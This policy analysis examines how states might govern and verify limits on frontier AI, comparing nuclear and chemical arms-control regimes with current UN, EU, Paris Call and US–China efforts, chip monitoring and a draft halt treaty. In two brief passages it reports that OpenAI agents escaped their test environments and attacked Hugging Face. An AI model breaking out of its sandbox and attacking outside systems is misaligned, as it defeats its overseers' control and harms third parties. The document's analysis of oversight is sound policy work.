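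India's nuclear test in May 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada, exposed the weakness of these arrangements. France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty or the committee. The United States therefore invited six other suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, to secret talks in London in 1975.

Those talks produced the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 members. Under the guidelines, members agreed to sell listed items only to buyers that accepted inspection of those items, and to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The group has no inspectors. It decides by consensus, and each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences.

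The Nuclear Suppliers Group's record is mixed. France cancelled sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, largely under American pressure, but West Germany went ahead with its deal with Brazil. China joined in 2004 and later built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that it had promised them before joining.

US–Soviet cooperation covered some of the gaps. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Inspectors had no right to go there because South Africa had not joined the treaty. The Soviet Union told the United States, American intelligence confirmed the finding, and Western governments pressed South Africa until it abandoned the site.

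Control of supply also helped. In the early 1970s the United States enriched nearly all the reactor fuel sold outside the communist countries, so it could set conditions. But in 1974 it stopped taking new enrichment orders because its plants had no spare capacity, and it made some existing contracts conditional, including Brazil's. This uncertainty about supply was one reason Brazil turned to West Germany, and it encouraged European governments to expand their own enrichment industry.

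It is hard to say which of these mattered most. The Nuclear Suppliers Group held no meetings between 1978 and 1991, yet the wider system survived, which suggests that the superpowers' shared interest mattered more than the group's procedures. But in those years Pakistan developed its enrichment plant and Iraq bought much of its equipment in Europe, so the neglect did harm.

The patchwork of nuclear rules also had a shared accounting system. Nearly all governments report to the IAEA, whatever other groups they belong to, so it can match one country's exports with another's imports. Euratom and ABACC work within that system rather than competing with it.

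### Who governs frontier AI in December 2026

The United Nations has the widest membership. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, has 40 experts who assess evidence about what AI can do and what harm it might cause. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's first report, in July, was meant to give governments a shared evidence base. A later brief described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. But the panel can't enter a laboratory or demand a company's records. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that scientific panels have to be politically realistic enough for governments to use and independent enough for people to believe.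 An inspectorate would also have to balance these two requirements.

The UN's other new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held its first meeting over two days in Geneva in July. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. The Dialogue is for discussion and has no inspectors either.

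The Security Council could in principle create an inspectorate, as it did for Iraq. On 23 September it held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The delegate of Russia, which has a veto on the Council, as does the United States, said that each country should decide its own controls, Xinhua's Chinese service reported.

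Smaller groups have promised more. Two days before that meeting, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission endorsed a statement asking UN members to explore creating an institution that could "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces the statement. Its supporters included Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

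President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the first signatories. Others joined, and two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak.

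The full text of Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) supports that criticism. Developers promise to disclose known risks, to build ways of shutting down models, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". National authorities remain in charge of oversight. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, which could save institutes from repeating the same work. They commit to sharing information and early warnings about serious incidents, but leave open whether this needs a new cooperation mechanism.

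The word "verification" appears in the list of urgent priorities in the Élysée's version of the declaration, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian version, perhaps because officials were still changing the text that day.

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested many frontier models, often before release. But Chatham House notes that regulators generally depend on what developers report or on voluntary access agreements. It also calculates that the UK institute's original budget, £100 million over two years, was less than major AI companies spend in a week.

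The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, evaluate the models, and request access to their source code. It can fine companies that refuse. But the law exempts military systems and generally does not cover a model that a company has not yet put on the European market. It also gives European officials no right to inspect data centres outside the EU, such as those in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

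Guterres wants something broader. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common methods for verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He did not say who the overseers would be or what they could inspect. He leaves office at the end of December.

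The summit's own declaration instead emphasized the need for more investment in AI in poorer countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Many countries may want such help before they take on new duties, much as non-nuclear states wanted reactors.

| Body or agreement | Members | Main duties | Power to inspect |
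|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assess evidence | None |
| Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Discuss | None |
| Call for Control | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Explore a new institution | None |
| Paris Call | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders, by Macron's count | Disclose risks, share warnings, support some outside tests | None |
| National safety institutes | One government each | Test models | Mostly with the company's consent |
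| European Commission, under the AI Act | 27 EU countries | Enforce binding rules | Can evaluate models on the EU market |
| Framework proposed in Barbados | None yet | Not yet written | Undecided |

No international body can inspect a data centre or check a training run without the company's consent. The European Commission comes closest to having inspectors with legal powers, but only for products on the EU market.

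### One agency or several linked bodies?

In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the IAEA, and Guterres supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that hopes for a single body had already faded. It predicted a "regime complex" like the one for climate change, in which institutions overlap and none is in charge of the others.

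One argument for this arrangement is that different jobs need different members. Every country can use scientific advice, but a small group of countries might have to handle military risks. Separate groups can also start with informal rules and tighten them later, without waiting for a treaty that everyone will ratify. The number of bodies grew in 2026, as predicted, and the Paris Call shows that governments can agree quickly when they leave the hardest questions open.

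Carnegie also acknowledges that, with nobody in charge, the institutions may leave gaps, duplicate work and make it hard to hold governments to account. A government that dislikes one body can turn to another or create a rival. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented.

A central agency could keep one record of where chips are and what large clusters have done, so a company could not hide a run by splitting it between countries. It could hold everyone to the same standard and hire specialists that many small inspectorates would otherwise compete for. Countries without their own institutes, such as Barbados, cannot test a frontier model the way Britain can, but they would get the agency's findings. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained at the summit that small states often have little say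 in rules that affect them.

But a central agency would need the agreement of governments that currently want very different things. Chatham House warns that the UN usually decides by consensus, which tends to produce the weakest text that everyone can accept. It thinks lasting AI governance may emerge only after a crisis. A single agency would also attract spies, since it might hold sensitive information about every leading developer. Iran obtained confidential IAEA documents, and far more capable spies would try to steal AI secrets.

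The nuclear record suggests that the answer depends on the task. Several bodies can study risks, test models and share incident warnings, and some overlap between them does little harm. But an agreement that limits training runs has to track the total, so it needs one set of accounts, or at least a rule that every inspectorate must share its records with the others. The common accounts could hold little more than the number of chips and the size of declared runs, while model weights and research stayed with national inspectors. That would reduce the damage from a leak, but each government would have to rely on foreign inspectors for the details.

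### Who must belong?

A group can include most countries and still leave out the ones that matter. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the world's strongest models, signed the Paris Call, but the US government did not. If it told them to withhold something from foreign evaluators, the declaration would give them no legal ground to refuse.

Covering most of the world's chips would not be enough either. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 20 million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 and monitors could account for 99% of them. The remaining 200,000 could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks if someone gathered them in one place. Members would therefore need to include every country able to host a cluster of that size, or have a way to keep chips out of those that didn't join.

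The second option is more realistic than it sounds because a few companies dominate chip-making. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A handful of governments could require sellers to record every advanced chip and supply only data centres that accept monitoring, as nuclear suppliers eventually did with reactors. Macron suggested a similar condition for models when he told the Barbados summit that access to markets should depend on accepting the Paris principles. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise limited trade with non-members.

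The main nuclear suppliers, however, included both superpowers, which cooperated to limit what third countries could do. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, so its export controls target the rival whose cooperation monitoring would need most. China has responded by building up its own chip industry. Inspection isn't the purpose of the US-led Pax Silica, though it may look like a suppliers' group. Chatham House describes it as a coalition for supply-chain security and economic advantage.

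Using control of supply can also push allies away, as it did in 1974. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that a brief US government suspension of two Anthropic models confirmed European worries about depending on American AI and strengthened the case for technological independence. Governments are already spending heavily on their own data centres and models, and ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) asks whether this spending will make coordination harder. It will probably make monitoring harder, because each new national cluster is another site to cover and weakens existing suppliers' influence.

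Smuggling creates another gap. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips were probably being smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle figure of 140,000. If 140,000 chips were all as fast as an H100 and in one cluster, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks. Smuggled chips are more likely to be scattered, and their owners have a strong reason to keep them out of any official count. A treaty that let buyers get chips legally if they declared them could reduce that problem, but only if the United States were willing to sell.

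Models that anyone can download make membership matter more. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) calculated from test scores that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is longer.

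Even if a group of Western governments monitored their own companies perfectly and stopped them from releasing a model with some dangerous ability, a developer outside the group could publish a comparable model within months if the lag stayed the same. Nobody could then recall the copies. The delay would still be useful for some purposes, such as repairing software before attackers could exploit it. To keep the ability out of circulation for longer, the group would have to include the developers of the best downloadable models, most of whom are in China.

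## Under what conditions would states accept inspection of AI?

Any limit on frontier AI would have to include the United States and China, because companies in those two countries train most of the strongest models. The nuclear, chemical and biological cases suggest five conditions that would make the two governments more likely to accept a limit and let inspectors check it.

| Condition | Evidence from earlier cases | AI in December 2026 |
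|---|---|---|
| Both sides fear the danger more than they value winning | The test ban of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis | Unmet |
| The first to succeed gains no lasting prize | The plan of 1946 failed while only the United States had the bomb | Unmet |
| Members benefit and outsiders pay a cost | Reactor sales, limits on trade in chemicals | Partly met: chip suppliers have influence over most countries, but less over China |
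| Industry can live with inspection | Chemical companies helped write their treaty, drug companies opposed theirs | Partly met: developers want verification tools but guard their methods |
| Inspectors can raise the alarm in time | Checks on declared plutonium and uranium | Unmet: nobody can yet verify what a large data centre is computing |

These conditions are not strict requirements. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention knowing that small violations might go undetected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep the lasting advantage of nuclear weapons, and nearly every other country still joined. But that treaty mostly restrained countries that were not competing with the superpowers, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the two leading AI powers.

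### Why the leader is harder to persuade

A government choosing between a race and a limit has to weigh the chance of disaster against the chance of winning. If a limit that both sides keep counts as zero, the government should prefer it to a race when

qD > (1 − q)[wV − (1 − w)L]

- q: the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for everyone
- D: how bad the catastrophe would be
- w: the government's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe
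- V: what winning is worth
- L: what losing costs

Suppose V and L are both 1 and D is 10. A government with an 80% chance of winning would prefer the limit only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 6%. With a 60% chance of winning, the threshold would be 2%. A government that expected to lose would prefer the limit even if it saw no risk of catastrophe.

A lasting advantage raises the stakes of both winning and losing. If V and L are both 5, a government with an 80% chance of winning prefers the limit only if it puts the risk at 23% or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. A leading government that accepted this figure would choose the limit if winning brought a temporary advantage and the race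 if it brought a lasting one. The numbers for V, L and D are invented, and someone who thinks extinction is far more than ten times as bad as losing would choose the limit at a much lower risk.

President Trump does not seem to accept that the risk to humanity from AI is anywhere near 10%. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump thinks beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race.

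President Xi talks more about the danger and says that AI must stay under human control. He may well mean it, but a government that is behind in AI gains from a slowdown whether or not it fears the technology. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union likewise wanted to ban it before agreeing on controls.

It is harder to say whether the winner would gain a lasting advantage. So far, leads have been short. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. But AI is now speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, and a company whose models improve its next models might extend its lead. US officials treat the country's lead as worth protecting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's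 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their agreements on AI are much vaguer than the fairly detailed trade plans from their first two meetings, which include a joint board to arrange tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods from each country.

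Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the Washington summit (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At the summit, the presidents agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

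*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts published by the two governments, which both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The American text uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". The governments promised the next exchange "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

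On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

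Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both thought some guardrails would be good, at least at a minimal level. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, as B.T.'s *Trump* (2026) reports. The next day he told journalists that he and Xi would develop joint guardrails, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026).

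More specifically, Bessent said both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. This extends what President Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions human control of AI in general but no agreement on military decisions.

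It is unclear whether the dialogue held a session in November. Neither Bessent's reported remarks after the summit nor the Chinese account mentions one or describes any joint work on testing. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Where each government stands on inspection

Neither government has mentioned inspection in what it has published about the dialogue or the incident channel. Their other statements give some idea of how each might respond to a proposal for inspection.

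The United States objects to the limits that inspectors would check and to any international body that might send them. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The same month, the White House science adviser told the Security Council that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

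China's position leaves more room for inspection. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the "main channel" for governing AI and is also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But supporting the United Nations does not commit China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

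Both countries let OPCW inspectors into their chemical plants, so neither rejects inspection on principle. If they refused to discuss inspecting AI, it would therefore be more because of their view of AI than any general objection to inspectors.

### Rewards and penalties

Nuclear suppliers could offer reactors to countries that accepted inspectors. Chip suppliers could make a similar offer to most countries, which cannot make advanced chips and have little prospect of training a frontier model. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members of an agreement security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions on countries that stay out.

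China is a harder case. Bessent says Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the best China can buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies have ordered few because the country is building its own chips. He also thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If he is right, an offer of better chips in return for monitoring would still be worth something to China, though less each year.

The United States has good reason to hesitate before offering chips in exchange for inspection. A country could not easily turn an inspected power reactor into a bomb factory unnoticed, but a chip bought for commercial work can also train a frontier model or run a military one. Supplying chips would therefore increase the capability that the agreement was meant to limit. The trade makes sense only if the monitoring works, and at present nobody can monitor a large data centre well enough.

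### What the companies want

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools that would let humanity deliberately set the pace of automated AI development, according to Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such tools.

AI companies have a reason to want inspection. A developer that is worried about the danger but slows down alone loses customers and staff to its competitors, while a rule that inspectors can check slows everyone. A slower pace would also protect today's leading companies from newcomers, which is a more self-interested reason to support such a rule. Chemical companies had similarly mixed motives for supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention.

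But asking for tools is much easier than admitting inspectors. Anthropic showed METR its research but kept most of the key evidence out of the published report. An inspectorate that reported privately to governments could avoid some of this difficulty, but companies would have to trust it not to leak.

The AI industry has not held trial inspections comparable to those the chemical industry held at working plants, but smaller tests have begun. Amodo is using one rack of chips to test a system that taps the network and repeats samples of the chips' work. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs racks inside a research cluster where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes its results more credible than a company's own. But a rack in a research cluster holds few commercial secrets, so these trials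 cannot show how a frontier developer would react to inspectors in its main data centre.

### The case for a verified halt

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft of an agreement to stop, possibly for decades, the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. MIRI thinks nobody knows how to control such AI. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and other countries would join under their influence.

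The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would find existing chips, gather them at monitored sites and track new ones from the factory. The draft also bans research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

The draft's limits are very low. Its ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times as many operations as the draft would allow. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach each limit if their chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40% of top speed.

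| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 days | 10 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

A single server with eight chips could reach the lower limit in about five weeks, so monitoring would have to cover very small sites. A site with 10,000 chips could break the ban in three days, while the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host keep inspectors waiting for more than four days after they arrive. Visits on request would therefore be too slow, and governments would need permanent monitoring at every large site.

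The low limit leaves time to respond before a violation becomes dangerous. A training run slightly above 10^24 operations would produce nothing more dangerous than models people can already download, at least with today's methods. A violator with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach 10^26. The limits on Iran's uranium left time to respond in a similar way.

Better training methods would shorten that warning, so the draft also restricts research. These restrictions are probably its weakest part, because inspectors can count chips, but a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads and on their laptops. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research. Outsiders got their best information about the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector, about 15 years after the programme began to expand.

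The argument for a halt is that if superintelligence would probably kill everyone, winning the race is worthless, so each government should want to stop even if it detests the other. The draft acknowledges that a halt would give up the American lead and some useful AI, that verification might leak secrets, and that the political will does not yet exist. It is meant to be ready if governments change their minds.

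If the United States and China accepted inspection of AI, they would run a system that kept every other state behind them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived a similar inequality for more than half a century, but its two leading powers already had the weapons they wanted. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would also have to give up something they were both still trying to get.

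### The case for slowing down

In their July statement, the developers ask for less than a halt. The statement concerns the point at which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, when progress could become too fast for anyone to test each new model properly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also written in favour of pacing the development of frontier AI. On this view, the world could still benefit from better AI and have time to find problems before the next model arrives.

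A slowdown could rest on narrow claims that a company can prove without revealing much else. Amodo gives three examples:

- A group of chips is only running existing models and is not training new ones.
- The model doing a company's internal research is a particular one that has passed agreed tests.
- Training follows code and data that the parties have agreed on.

Small violations would also matter less than under a halt. If both countries are allowed to train large models, a hidden cluster of a few thousand chips gives its owner little advantage.

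Governments can't check compliance with a limit on the speed of AI development unless they can measure that speed. METR thought Anthropic's speed-up might be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, so its evidence could not have shown whether the company had broken a treaty that allowed 1.5. An agreement would probably have to limit things that inspectors can count, such as the computing power a company spends on automated research, and governments would have to revise those limits as methods improved.

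### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House suspects that governments will accept lasting rules only after a crisis. Many of the earlier cases support this. Exporters tightened nuclear sales after India's test, and the Additional Protocol followed the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments agreed within five months on a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents.

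AI may already have had a small version of this. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked another company. Prominent people in technology and politics then called for stricter rules, and in September the two presidents agreed on the incident channel. Chatham House's argument would lead us to expect a modest agreement after a modest scare, but the sequence does not prove that the scare caused the agreement.

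A crisis does not always make states more willing to accept inspection. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet government lied about the cause. After an AI disaster, governments might blame each other's models or decide that they needed better ones for defence.

Scher and colleagues also warn that waiting could make verification impossible. AI might improve itself too quickly, more countries might learn to make chips, and the chips might spread to places nobody monitors. Even after a crisis, governments could agree only on checks that somebody had already developed.

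### Rules about use, or no limits at all

Bessent argues that the United States should not hold back because other countries won't. If China's models are already helping hackers, as he says, then a limit that China evades would leave the United States with weaker defences. It would also delay medicines and other benefits to protect against a danger that may never come. This position is reasonable for someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely and cheating is likely. It is less convincing as a long-term defence, because competitors have been copying or matching new abilities within months.

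Others, including Vaynman and Volpe in the case of military AI, prefer rules about what governments do with AI to rules about how capable it becomes. The understanding that Bessent described in Shenzhen is a rule about use. It does not require either side to give up its lead or expose its data centres.

The Geneva Protocol was also a rule about use, but when Iraq broke it, investigators could find traces of mustard gas in soil and wounds. A missile strike, by contrast, looks the same from outside whether an officer or a program ordered it. Even an officer's approval may mean little if the officer has ten seconds to accept a computer's recommendation. A promise to keep humans involved may still influence how each army designs its systems, but a rival could not tell whether the army was keeping it.

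### Small steps, and what they would reveal

Governments could take smaller steps before agreeing to any limit. Some would help them prepare for inspection, and some would help them judge whether the other side might ever accept it.

| Step | What a government would reveal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | That one of its models caused trouble, and roughly how | Agreed in September, but details unclear |
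| Exchanges of verification experts | Who its specialists are and which problems worry them | Independent researchers already work together |
| Advance notice of large training runs | When its next models are coming and how large they are | No agreement |
| Joint technical tests | Little on an old model, much more at a working data centre | Bessent expected talks on testing methods |

Agreeing to a step is good evidence that a government is willing to accept inspection only if an unwilling government would probably refuse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that a government would eventually accept inspectors, and that a willing government would agree to a given step nine times in ten. If an unwilling government would agree eight times in ten, agreement raises the chance only to 22%. If an unwilling government would agree just two times in ten, agreement raises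 it to 53%. Steps that demand little of a government are therefore weak evidence that it will later accept inspectors.

**Incident notices** are easy to promise. They become informative when a government has something embarrassing to report. If one of its models escaped and attacked computers abroad, prompt notice would show that it was willing to admit a failure to its rival. If no notices came, nobody could tell whether there had been no incidents or whether incidents had gone unreported.

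**Exchanges of experts** would be weak evidence that governments are willing to accept inspection, since they can send scientists abroad for years without conceding anything. Exchanges could still be the most useful preparation for inspection. Chinese and Western researchers have already published a joint paper on verification, and official exchanges could bring in people who know how data centres work in practice and what their governments most want to protect.

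**Advance notice of training runs** has a precedent in missile tests. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range missile. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue these notices, although it was refusing to admit American inspectors. So a government may be willing to send notices and still reject inspections.

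Notice of a training run would reveal more than notice of a missile test, because it would tell a competitor when to expect a new model. It would also be harder to check. Satellites can detect an unannounced launch but not a training run, although unusual power use might reveal a very large one. Giving honest notice of its largest runs would put a government at a real disadvantage, so agreeing to do so would be better evidence that it might accept inspection than agreeing to an incident channel.

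The two countries could begin joint tests in a third country, using rented chips and a model that anyone can download. These tests would show whether the equipment worked and would risk no secrets, so even a government that opposed inspection might agree to them.

A test inside a working data centre in each country would be much stronger evidence. The closest precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment at the American and Soviet nuclear test sites in 1988. For AI, each side could let the other's engineers attach a monitoring device to one section of a commercial data centre for a week, after both had examined the device. The hosts would learn how much information the device revealed, and the visitors would learn how easily someone could fool it. Neither government has publicly proposed such a test.
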